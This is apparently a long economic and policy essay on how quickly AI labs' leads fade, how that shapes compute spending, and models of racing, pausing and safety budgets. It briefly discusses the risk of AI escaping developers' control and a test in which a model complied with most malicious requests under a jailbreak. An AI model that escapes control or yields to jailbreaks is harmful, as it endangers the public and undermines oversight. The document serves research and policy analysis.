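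A short half-life also gives companies good reason to use new compute at once. If a lead has a four-month half-life, a company that leaves it unused for two months loses more than a quarter of the lead's value. Anthropic, for example, doubled Claude Code's usage limits as soon as it had rented Colossus 1.

### What it costs to keep a lead

To keep its lead, a company has to grow as fast as its rivals and also replace the capacity it retires. Each year it has to spend

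spending = (g + w) × K

where K is what its whole fleet would cost at current prices, g is the growth rate it has to match, and w is the share of capacity it retires each year. Retirement (w) describes the machines and is a different quantity from d, which describes how fast the profit from being ahead fades. For a fleet worth $100 billion, the yearly spending is as follows.

| Growth the company has to match | w = 0.20 | w = 0.35 | Increase |
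|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 billion | $35 billion | 75% |
| Doubling every year (g = 0.69) | $89 billion | $104 billion | 17% |
| Tripling every year (g = 1.10) | $130 billion | $145 billion | 12% |
| Quadrupling every year (g = 1.39) | $159 billion | $174 billion | 9% |

If rivals triple their capacity every year, much faster chip wear adds $15 billion to the leader's bill. Rivals quadrupling their capacity instead would add $29 billion, so the pace of their building matters more to the leader than the dispute over how long chips last.

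Replacing hardware becomes the main expense once growth stops. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that a permanent rise in demand for computing leads to continuing investment rather than a single burst of construction, because owners have to keep replacing short-lived hardware. Unlike spending on growth, which adds capacity that can earn more, replacement spending only preserves what the company already had.

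### Reasons to wait and reasons to hurry

Chips keep improving, which is a reason to buy them later. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar is rising by a factor of 1.49 a year. The H100 bought in late 2023 cost its owner $40,000, including its share of the server and network. If the price of the same compute fell at that rate, a buyer who waited a year would pay about $26,800 and earn $4,000 in interest, gaining about $17,200 by waiting. The 2023 buyer earned $32,500 in the first year, so buying immediately was the better choice. A buyer who could rent the chip out for only $2.35 an hour would have earned about $12,000 and should have waited.

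Uncertainty makes waiting more valuable. In the theory of investment that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out in 1994, a company should require more than a small expected profit before making a purchase it cannot undo, because buying ends its freedom to decide later with better information. Economists call this freedom a real option.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies the same theory to businesses that install AI systems. Its model includes a parameter for how much later progress an installed system can absorb. Data center owners face a similar question, because a hall that can take liquid-cooled racks gains a lot from the next generation of chips, while an air-cooled hall gains little.

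Competition can give firms a strong reason to start early. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues showed in 1983 that a firm with a tiny head start in a patent race can sometimes drive its rival out immediately, because the rival foresees that it will lose whatever it spends. This effect, called preemption, fails if the follower can leapfrog, meaning that a lucky discovery can put it in front. Christopher Harris and John Vickers showed in 1987 that when progress is uncertain, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) builds on this work.

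These results suggest that short leads in AI do not reduce the incentive to race. A follower that can catch up within months has little reason to give up, and the leader is unlikely to ease off while a rival is close behind.

When both forces are present, the outcome depends on how strong each one is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes a 2002 result by Helen Weeds in which uncertainty is so great that both competitors hold back from investing. AI companies have not held back. One likely reason is that compute earns money during the race, whereas an unfinished patent project earns nothing.

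### How rivals' spending shortens a lead

So far the fading rate d has been a fixed number, but it depends on what rivals do. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model this directly. Their "capital" is a company's AI model, and customers value it by comparing it with competing models. The model therefore loses value whenever a rival improves its own, even if nothing about it has changed. With their parameters, the yearly loss is

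loss of value = 0.08 + 2.875 × (growth of the frontier) + 0.6 × (gap to the leader)

The 0.08 is ordinary wear. The 2.875 comes from assuming four competing firms and customers who respond strongly to quality. The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's capability to the company's own.

Zhang and Zhang assume that the frontier advances by 10% a year. Under that assumption, a leader that stops investing loses about 37% of its model's value a year, nearly 30% to the advancing frontier and 8% to wear. (Elsewhere they give this total as 23%, which does not follow from their parameters.) A company that has fallen behind loses over 40% a year.

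Zhang and Zhang also simulate what happens when one of the four firms raises its investment rate by half. That firm takes nearly the whole market within five years. The other three would have had to spend about 1.7 times as much on research to keep their shares, but in the simulation they carry on as before. Real rivals respond, so the result is more useful for showing what happens to companies that fail to react than for predicting what this industry will do.

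Zhang and Zhang calibrated these numbers to resemble the industry and did not estimate them from its accounts. A loss of 37% a year means a half-life of almost two years, far longer than the four months by which open models trail.

Zhang and Zhang's condition for a winner-takes-all market is also unreliable. In their formula, a stable market with several firms becomes winner-takes-all when the benefit of learning from users' data exceeds 0.6. They classify their baseline as stable, but their parameters give a steady-state benefit of about 1.6.

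Each company's investment shortens the other companies' leads, but no company takes that loss into account when deciding how much to invest. Together they may therefore spend more on getting ahead than they would if they could agree on a common pace. The reasoning behind this effect is more convincing than the estimates of its size.

### What companies did in 2025 and 2026

The largest buyers raised their capital spending plans for 2026 during the year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects what each told investors. If short leads discouraged investment, spending should have slowed.

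| Company | Capital spending planned for 2026, as of October | Rise since January (between midpoints of the ranges) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $170 billion | up to 21%, from an outside estimate of at least $140 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 12% |
| Google | $195–205 billion | 11% |
| Amazon | $220 billion | 10% |
| All four | $720–740 billion | up to 13% |

The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so their plans imply at most about $225 billion in the fourth quarter, little more than in the third. Such a small increase may be a first sign of slower growth, or it may reflect late deliveries, which Microsoft blamed in October when it cut its plan from $175 billion. Microsoft's figure also understates its plans, because an accounting change in July moved some data center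 leases out of capital spending.

The spending strains even these companies. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports a London research firm's forecast that the spending will take up almost all the cash their businesses generate. Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion within a year, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

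#### Building too much

Mark Zuckerberg has argued for risking building too much capacity. On Meta's earnings call in October 2025 (PYMNTS, *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as 'Superintelligence' Drive Accelerates*), he said the company was "aggressively front-loading" capacity in case superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, came early. At worst, he said, according to Gizmodo, Meta would have to slow construction while it grew into what it had built.

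That worst case is worse when a company's computing needs grow slowly. A company that has built 50% more than it needs will use the surplus in less than five months if its needs triple every year. If they grow by 20% a year, it will take more than two years, and the idle chips will lose value the whole time. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore strong during a boom but weak when it ends.

Meta can also rent surplus capacity to others. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta stock drops 10% as free cash flow gets crushed*, reports that Zuckerberg hinted at a cloud business in July, as the shares fell on news that costs had risen by 55%. Buying chips is easier to reverse if a company can rent them out, so it has less reason to wait. SpaceXAI found a tenant for Colossus 1 during a shortage, but tenants would be harder to find in a glut, when every company with surplus chips would be looking for them at once.

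*Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported in October that Meta's capital spending had nearly doubled in a year. Meta's new model, Muse Wonder, was then far behind the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index, but the company raised the lower end of its spending plan by $5 billion. A company that expected to stay behind would probably have cut its spending.

#### Building too little

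Microsoft's experience shows why executives fear building too little. The company retreated from leases in early 2025 and then ran short of powered buildings. Amy Hood, its finance chief, told investors it was "safe to say" that revenue could have been higher without the shortage, though she could not say exactly by how much, according to CIO Dive. Demand still exceeded supply a year later.

Microsoft now tries to keep its chip investments flexible by spreading purchases over several generations. It also told investors that it matches the lives of its chips to the lengths of customers' contracts and installs the equipment only when a contract starts (Microsoft, 2025).

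In July 2026 an analyst asked Microsoft how it would protect itself if the industry had overbuilt. Microsoft (2026) answered that it would slow its chip purchases, stagger its construction, and "late bind" the most expensive parts, committing to them as late as possible. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, added that everyone was reading about 1873, the year an American railroad boom ended in a panic.

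Preparing land and buildings early and buying chips late is close to what the theory of real options recommends. Land and buildings take years to prepare and last through many generations of chips, so a company that builds early can later install whatever chip is best. Chips cost more and lose value faster, so it should wait to buy them. Short-lived equipment rose from about half of Microsoft's $34.9 billion in capital spending in the third quarter of 2025 to about two thirds of $41 billion in the second quarter of 2026, though the timing of large leases can shift the split from quarter to quarter.

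Companies that borrow to pay for long-lived sites have less room to adjust. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) warns that a data center's economic life can be shorter than the term of its financing, and compares this to telecom companies' overbuilding of fiber around 2000. Customers eventually used the fiber, but often too late for those who had paid for it.

Flexible contracts pass the risk on to someone else, usually at a price, as Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals from SpaceX show.

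#### Race or ordinary demand

Most of this behavior would also make sense without a race. Hood justified Microsoft's purchases by pointing to contracts the company had already signed, and nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than frontier developers. Zuckerberg's remark is better evidence of racing, because he described capacity as preparation for an event that might come early.

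Spending also kept rising as H100 rents fell. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in all of 2024 and about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone. Buyers who cared only about current rents should have hesitated, but buyers who correctly foresaw the 2026 shortage would also have kept spending. The evidence is consistent with both demand from paying customers, which would explain most of the spending, and fear of falling behind, which would make companies more willing to build ahead of demand.

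Short leads seem to have affected what companies buy more than how much they buy. Companies still expand as fast as they can, but they have become careful about committing to any one generation of chips.

### If winning is final

This changes if the race has a finish line. Tan assumes that the first developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all human cognitive work, gains military, political and economic dominance, while the second gets approximately nothing. A lead then matters because its owner might reach AGI before losing it.

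Suppose that the line comes at an unpredictable moment, at a rate of h per year, and that whoever is ahead at that moment wins a prize W. If the leader loses its lead at rate d and never regains it, the lead is worth

value = W × h / (i + h + d)

| Average time until the finish line | Lead with a four-month half-life | Lead with a three-year half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8% of the prize | 38% |
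| 1 year | 31% | 75% |
| 6 months | 48% | 86% |

A lead of a few months is a modest advantage if the finish line is years away, but it is worth almost half the prize if the line is six months away. Because leads decay, the leader in such a race has little reason to slow down. If its lead is short, even a brief pause could let a rival win. Tan argues that the danger of a shared catastrophe does not make competitors more cautious either, since each would suffer it whoever caused it.

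#### Arguments for a finish line

The main argument that short leads still matter is that AI could speed up its own development, turning a short lead in time into a very large lead in ability. Suppose a leader's models double the pace of its research, and a rival reaches the same point four months later. The rival is still four months behind, but the gap in capability now equals eight months of progress at the old pace. If research sped up tenfold, it would equal 40 months.

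Tan adds that AGI would supply cognitive work at almost no extra cost, so the leader could apply its advantage in every field at once. If the leader could use that advantage to stop its rivals within four months, their ability to catch up later would not help them.

#### Arguments against it

The leader has to turn its advantage into lasting control before its rivals catch up, and that may take much longer than a few months. Factories, power plants and armies do not change as fast as software. In the simulations in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an overwhelming economic lead took a median of about ten years to develop, even with AI-run research. Governments and rivals would also react to a company or country that seemed about to dominate them.

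Second place has also been valuable so far. OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly overtaken each other, and both have grown greatly. Microsoft reported in July that the number of customers building with models from several suppliers had grown fivefold since the start of the year. Microsoft sells many companies' models and benefits when customers mix them, but the figure still suggests that buyers do not all move to whichever model is best.

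Zhang and Zhang's formula for market shares gives a moderate result even though it assumes customers care a great deal about quality. Among four firms with equal prices, one whose model is 10% more capable than the others gets 30% of the market instead of 25%, and one whose model is twice as capable gets 65%. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) likewise assumes no final winner. In its model, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, but the follower always earns something.

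The advantage of being first also affects whether rivals can cooperate. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the expected harm from losing control of AGI exceeds that advantage. Tan objects that their model describes the choice before a race starts, while his own describes competitors who already expect each other to accelerate.

The record up to 2026 favors the view that second place keeps its value, but it is not conclusive, because no company has built the kind of system the argument is about. Companies may act on the possibility of a finish line even if they think it unlikely. Suppose the prize is worth 100 years of the leader's initial extra profit, any finish line is five years away on average, and the lead has a half-life of four months. A company that thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that a finish line exists should value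 its lead at 15 months of that profit, nearly three times the 5.5 months it would be worth in an ordinary market.

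## What short-lived leads mean for safety spending and for pausing

A common argument for protecting a lead of a few months is that it gives a developer time to be careful. The developer can test a model for longer before release, or slow down while its researchers work out how to control more capable systems. Others argue that because the lead is so short, a country or company that gives up safety to get ahead accepts lasting harm for an advantage it will soon lose.

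### Two claims about what a lead buys

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for protecting a lead. If Chinese laboratories stay close behind, the company says, American and Chinese developers will feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. It thinks tighter export controls and action against distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It also expects safety talks with Chinese experts to go best while the United States is far ahead.

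*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that racing makes speed more valuable to companies, so they can be expected to invest less in responsible development. A company that moves money from safety to speed improves its own expected position in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to do the same. In the worst case, this continues until winning is barely worthwhile. The argument assumes that safety work speeds up development less than other spending does.

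Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a recent example of a lead that helped safety. The company first gave the model only to selected partners, who used it to find security flaws in their own software. Anthropic reports that Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Three months later, the Chinese model Kimi K3 still could not match the best American models at hacking, so defenders had a head start.

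But the holder of a lead can use the time to be careful or to earn money for its next expansion. A national lead also does not ease competition inside the country. Even if every Chinese laboratory were two years behind, OpenAI and Anthropic would still be weeks apart. A lead of 12 to 24 months would be far longer than the average seven-month lag that Epoch AI measured for Chinese models.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues against the idea that a country should drop safety rules to win the race, which the paper calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". According to Abiri, the idea makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers a lot, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment destroys.

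Abiri argues that leads in AI do not last. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one in a popular public ranking fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI compute. Abiri attributes the narrowing to cheaper methods and diffusion. A country that gives up oversight to gain a lead therefore accepts permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

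Percentages like these exaggerate how fast leads vanish, and CAISI estimated in 2026 that one leading Chinese model was eight months behind. Eight months is still a short lead, so the claim that leads are short holds up better than the inference that they are not worth having. Abiri concedes that giving up safety might be rational if a year of superiority were decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the same possibility as a key issue, and warns that fear of a rival's decisive advantage could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

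The evidence that safety rules cause little delay is also mixed. Abiri cites a British program for testing financial products under supervision, which cut the time to authorization by 40%. But he reports that a mandatory security review held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months. A delay that long would erase a four-month lead. Chinese regulators later cleared most leading models within weeks, so the delay depends heavily on how a government runs its reviews.

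Anthropic's argument is about how close the rivals are, and Abiri's is about how much being first is worth. A short-lived lead can affect both.

### How closeness leads to corner-cutting

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a safe win is worth 1 to the winner. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

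Suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the second team has to choose a safety level below s − Δ, where s is the leader's. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). Overtaking does not pay as long as s × e is no larger than Δ, so the leader can choose

safety = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

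A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.15, the chance rises to 85%. But if the teams also mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), the leader again chooses a safety level of 0.3.

The formula helps settle part of the argument between Anthropic and Abiri. A smaller lead makes the leader less careful, as Anthropic fears. But if leads are short because followers soon get everything the leader had, losing also matters less, which encourages the leader to be more careful. The worst case is a small lead in a race whose result everyone believes will be final.

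The number of rivals and what they know about each other also matter. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for teams with full enmity, whose capabilities can differ by up to twice the most a team can gain by cutting safety.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with 2 teams | With 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
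| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the danger because a leader that sees a close rival knows it has to hurry. Frontier developers are probably near the bottom row, since they compare each other's released models within days. But the model leaves out time. In it, each team chooses its safety level only once, and safety work never makes a product better.

#### When a small advantage is worse than none

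In the model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, and it can also make the system harder to keep safe. With Xs for the compute spent on safety and Xp for the compute spent on performance,

performance = B × Xp^β

odds of avoiding a disaster = A × Xs^α × performance^(−θ)

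A and B measure how productive each kind of work is, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If α and β are both 0.5 and every developer doubles both kinds of spending, the odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). They rise by 19% at θ = 0.5 and fall by 16% at θ = 1.5. Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper compute makes a race between equals safer only if θ is below α/β.

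In one model, a subsidy gives one developer cheaper compute than its rival, which amounts to an infrastructure lead. If the subsidy is large enough, the rival can hardly compete, and the favored developer can use its cheap compute for safety until the risk nearly disappears. A small subsidy can instead increase the risk, because when safety is hard to combine with performance, the favored developer first uses its advantage to improve performance.

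Favoring a careful developer does not reliably improve safety either. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more worried about safety often lowers overall safety, because its rival cuts back on safety to keep up. This weakens the claim that the world is safer whenever the more responsible company leads.

The results also depend on the prize being fixed. If better performance earns money even without a race, as it does for AI companies, a large lead no longer guarantees high safety. The researchers tested their claims by computer at many points but did not prove them in general. The model includes the size of a lead but not its duration, though a lead that lasts only months probably resembles the small subsidy more than the large one.

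#### When governments choose

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers two countries that either race toward superintelligence, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. The countries' choices depend on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, and how bad they think losing control would be.

- When the countries are almost level and do not fear a catastrophe enough, both race, even if they expect the race to end badly.
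- When the leader fears a catastrophe and the follower fears it less, the leader pauses and the follower races for a small chance to overtake.
- When both fear it more, each would pause if it could trust the other to do so.
- When both fear it enough, each pauses whatever the other does.

The smaller the winner's advantage, the less severe a catastrophe has to be for a joint pause to be stable. Short-lived leads keep the countries close, which favors racing, but they also make victory less valuable, which favors a pause. Roussel and colleagues do not estimate which effect is larger. They take the 15% from surveys of experts and leave the other quantities unspecified.

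### When every developer shares the risk

Fudenberg and Koh model the race over time. Two companies choose how fast to advance, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady speed. Whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at full speed or "pace", advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

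When racing carries little risk, the companies always race. When the risk is high, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do.

In one example, two level companies would each earn 16% more by pacing together than by racing forever. But if a company slightly ahead slows down and its rival never does, the leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing. The slowdown ends when the rival catches up, and the race resumes. A lead half as large would give the leader half as many safe months. So when a lead is short, what the rival will do after catching up matters more than the lead itself.

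Hidden models make pacing harder because a company that develops a stronger model in secret can build a lead before its rival reacts. With the growth rates from the same example and a constant risk, the formula implies that raising that risk from 0.7 to 0.9 triples the delay an agreement could survive. The delay is in the formula's time units, not months. Delays also occur in practice, as when Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before any partner did.

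In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models how much competition speeds companies through the period from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits how much compute each can put into capability research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4%.

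In the limiting case where every company published its findings immediately, no lead would last. The companies would slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without one, because none could get ahead and each would bear the whole risk that its own research added. In practice, findings spread more slowly. A leader that followers copy after four months still has four months of profit, so it still has a reason to hurry, though a smaller one than if its lead lasted for years.

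On September 29, 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, such an accord can lower risk but cannot slow the race. Requiring every company to devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5% would lower the model's chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%.

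The speeds and probabilities come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. Gan also chose the strength of competition so that the companies would spend half their compute on research. The comparison between racing and a common rule is more useful than any single number in it.

### How long a leader could pause

Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, or "pacing the frontier," to give safety research time to catch up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the necessary tools. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, finds the word "pacing" too vague because it could cover many policies, but supports preparing the option.

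The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to agree. According to a summary from Fudan University, this is because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long a leading country could stop before a follower caught up. The follower advances in two ways:

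follower's speed = own research + δ × (gap to the leader)

The second part is diffusion, in which the follower closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader. When the leader stops, the gap shrinks, so the follower has less left to learn and slows down.

In a simple model where compute doesn't grow, suppose the leader pauses and a follower six months behind gets about 80% of its progress from diffusion. The follower closes roughly two thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six, so the leader can pause for 12 months before losing its lead. With the same mix of diffusion and own research, the four-month lag of open-weight models would allow a pause of about eight months.

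In the simple version, the share δ is about 13% a month, so the effect of any one-time change in the gap halves in about five months. A leader that stops for a month to test a model loses a month of its lead. The follower then has less to copy, so the leader regains half of the loss within five months if it returns to its old speed. An extra month of lead gained by skipping tests shrinks just as fast. This supports Abiri's argument where followers mostly copy, but it does not apply to rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which do most of their research themselves.

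#### Why the time left gets shorter

The full model adds growing compute. Compute doubles every six months, and research output rises with its square root, so it doubles every year. If the follower relies only on its own research and has κ times the leader's research output, it catches up from L months behind in

catch-up time = 12 × log₂(1 + (1 − 2^(−L/12)) / κ)

For a follower six months behind with equal compute, κ is 1 and the formula gives a catch-up time of 4.4 months. That is less than six because the follower now has more compute than the leader had when it made the same progress. A lead in compute therefore protects a pause more than a lead in model quality alone.

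If both countries agree to stop research while their data centers keep growing, the gap in capability stays the same. But a country that secretly restarts its research would have more compute for it each month. Gan calculates how this affects an agreement between a leader and a follower that depends heavily on diffusion.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time if it cheats | Average time to detection that deters cheating | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs (a race is worth 1) |
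|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

The detection times look surprisingly long. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country before monitoring costs, cheating without being discovered is worth 3.2, and a race, which follows if the cheating is discovered in time, is worth 1.0. A country no longer gains by cheating once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32% (0.7 / 2.2). At that level, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three, so a government worried that its rival might cheat even without an incentive to would want much closer monitoring.

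As catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to find violations faster, which costs more. After month 18.9, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. If the follower had the leader's compute, its catch-up time would be 4.4 months, too short for the agreement to be worthwhile even on the first day unless monitoring became much cheaper. If monitoring cost half as much, the original agreement would stay worthwhile until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worthwhile even at the start.

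In this model, the catch-up time changes only because compute grows, so it would stay at 12 months if the agreement also stopped new data centers from opening. Large construction sites are easier to see than research, but satellite images alone would not be enough to verify compliance, since Epoch AI's site data cover less than half of the world's AI compute.

#### What the numbers rest on

Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time as inputs from the AI Futures Project and fitted the importance of diffusion to match them. The 4.4 months follow from the assumed compute growth and square-root rule. No evidence supports the values that the countries place on survival and control, and Gan does not claim any. The 18.9 months therefore illustrate how an agreement can run out but are a poor guide to when a real one would.

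Other assumptions matter even more.

- *What ends the danger.* If the first country to finish can also stop the other's dangerous development, a 12-month pause by the leader alone, with its research compute moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. If the follower's development simply continues, the chance falls only from 99% to 94%.
- *What counts as losing.* In one simulation, the follower cheats from the start and overtakes the waiting leader. The leader still reaches the final stage first, because it restarts after 36 months with much more compute. A temporary loss of the lead matters only if the follower can use it before then.
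- *How bad a race looks.* With the scenario's own catastrophe risks, restarting would be so dangerous that the leader would not carry out its threat to do so. The agreement would then work only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less deadly, to month 10.4.

The model is still useful for ranking these factors. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the leader's 12-month lead, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5. Better protection of research secrets may extend the lead more than chip controls if the follower copies a lot, but compute matters most if it does its own research.

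### What developers have done

None of these papers tests its model's predictions against developers' safety budgets. Whether shorter leads reduce safety spending is therefore still an empirical question, and the evidence consists mainly of individual cases.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team that would study how to control superintelligent AI. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had come second to products. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. That summer OpenAI told US senators that the promise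 had always covered safety work across the whole company.

Under that reading, outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI kept the promise, because much research makes a model both safer and more useful. Even if it did, a safety budget that does not grow with the company soon becomes a small share of its compute. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, so 20% of its capacity at the end of 2023 was a little over 1% of its capacity two years later.

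Later disclosures do little to fill the gap. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 research compute separates final training runs from other work, but it does not separate safety research from capability research. Gan's scenario assumes a starting figure of 5% for safety, which cannot substitute for a disclosed budget.

There is somewhat more evidence about testing time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, down from months, and that people familiar with the work blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient. By contrast, SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic held Fable 5 back for almost four months after training it. Anthropic was ahead at the time, so the case fits the claim that a lead gives a company more time for testing, but one company's choice cannot confirm it.

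#### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The clearest documented link between competition and safety is in the developers' own safety policies. Several of these policies allow a developer to weaken its safeguards if a rival has none.

| Policy | When the company may do less |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this, announce the change, and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. |
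| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections. |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, 2025 versions | Another developer reaches, or is about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Anthropic no longer promises to stop on its own. According to TIME, it would delay development if it considered itself the leader and the risk of catastrophe significant. |

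Under the rule in the last row, a company's caution depends on whether it is ahead. A company whose lead lasts only weeks may seldom be sure enough of its position to apply the rule, and two companies that are level can each conclude that the rule does not apply to them.

Shorter lags also mean the other clauses apply sooner. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around safeguards), compared with 8% for American models. If an open-weight model with so little protection reaches a dangerous capability four months after the leader, the leader's safeguards against misuse have protected the public for only about four months. That weakens the case for spending heavily on those safeguards, but not the case for preventing a company's own models from escaping its control, since the leader's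 models pose that risk first. The clauses permit weaker safeguards, but they are not evidence that a company has weakened its own.

#### Whether compute commitments squeeze safety

*Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) asserts that ever larger experiments leave less talent and compute for safety research, though it does not measure this. The case of OpenAI's dissolved safety team shows that safety researchers can lose out when teams inside a company compete for chips. But that team lost out in 2023 and 2024, before OpenAI signed its largest contracts, so the case cannot show that fixed commitments were the cause.

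The rest of this section is inference, and it supports different conclusions. During a shortage, chips used for safety research could be serving paying customers instead. If Anthropic had spent 5% of its compute on safety and moved that share to customers at its average revenue per dollar of compute, it would have earned about $850 million more in the third quarter of 2026. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in future payments will be strongly tempted to make that switch.

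If demand fell short, the same contracts would leave the company paying for chips it didn't need. Compute for safety research would then cost little more than electricity, but the company would be short of cash and might cut the researchers. Fixed commitments therefore put safety compute most at risk when demand is high and safety staff most at risk when it is low. Outsiders could check whether this happens only if each developer reported every quarter how much compute and how many staff it assigns to safety, using the same definition each time.
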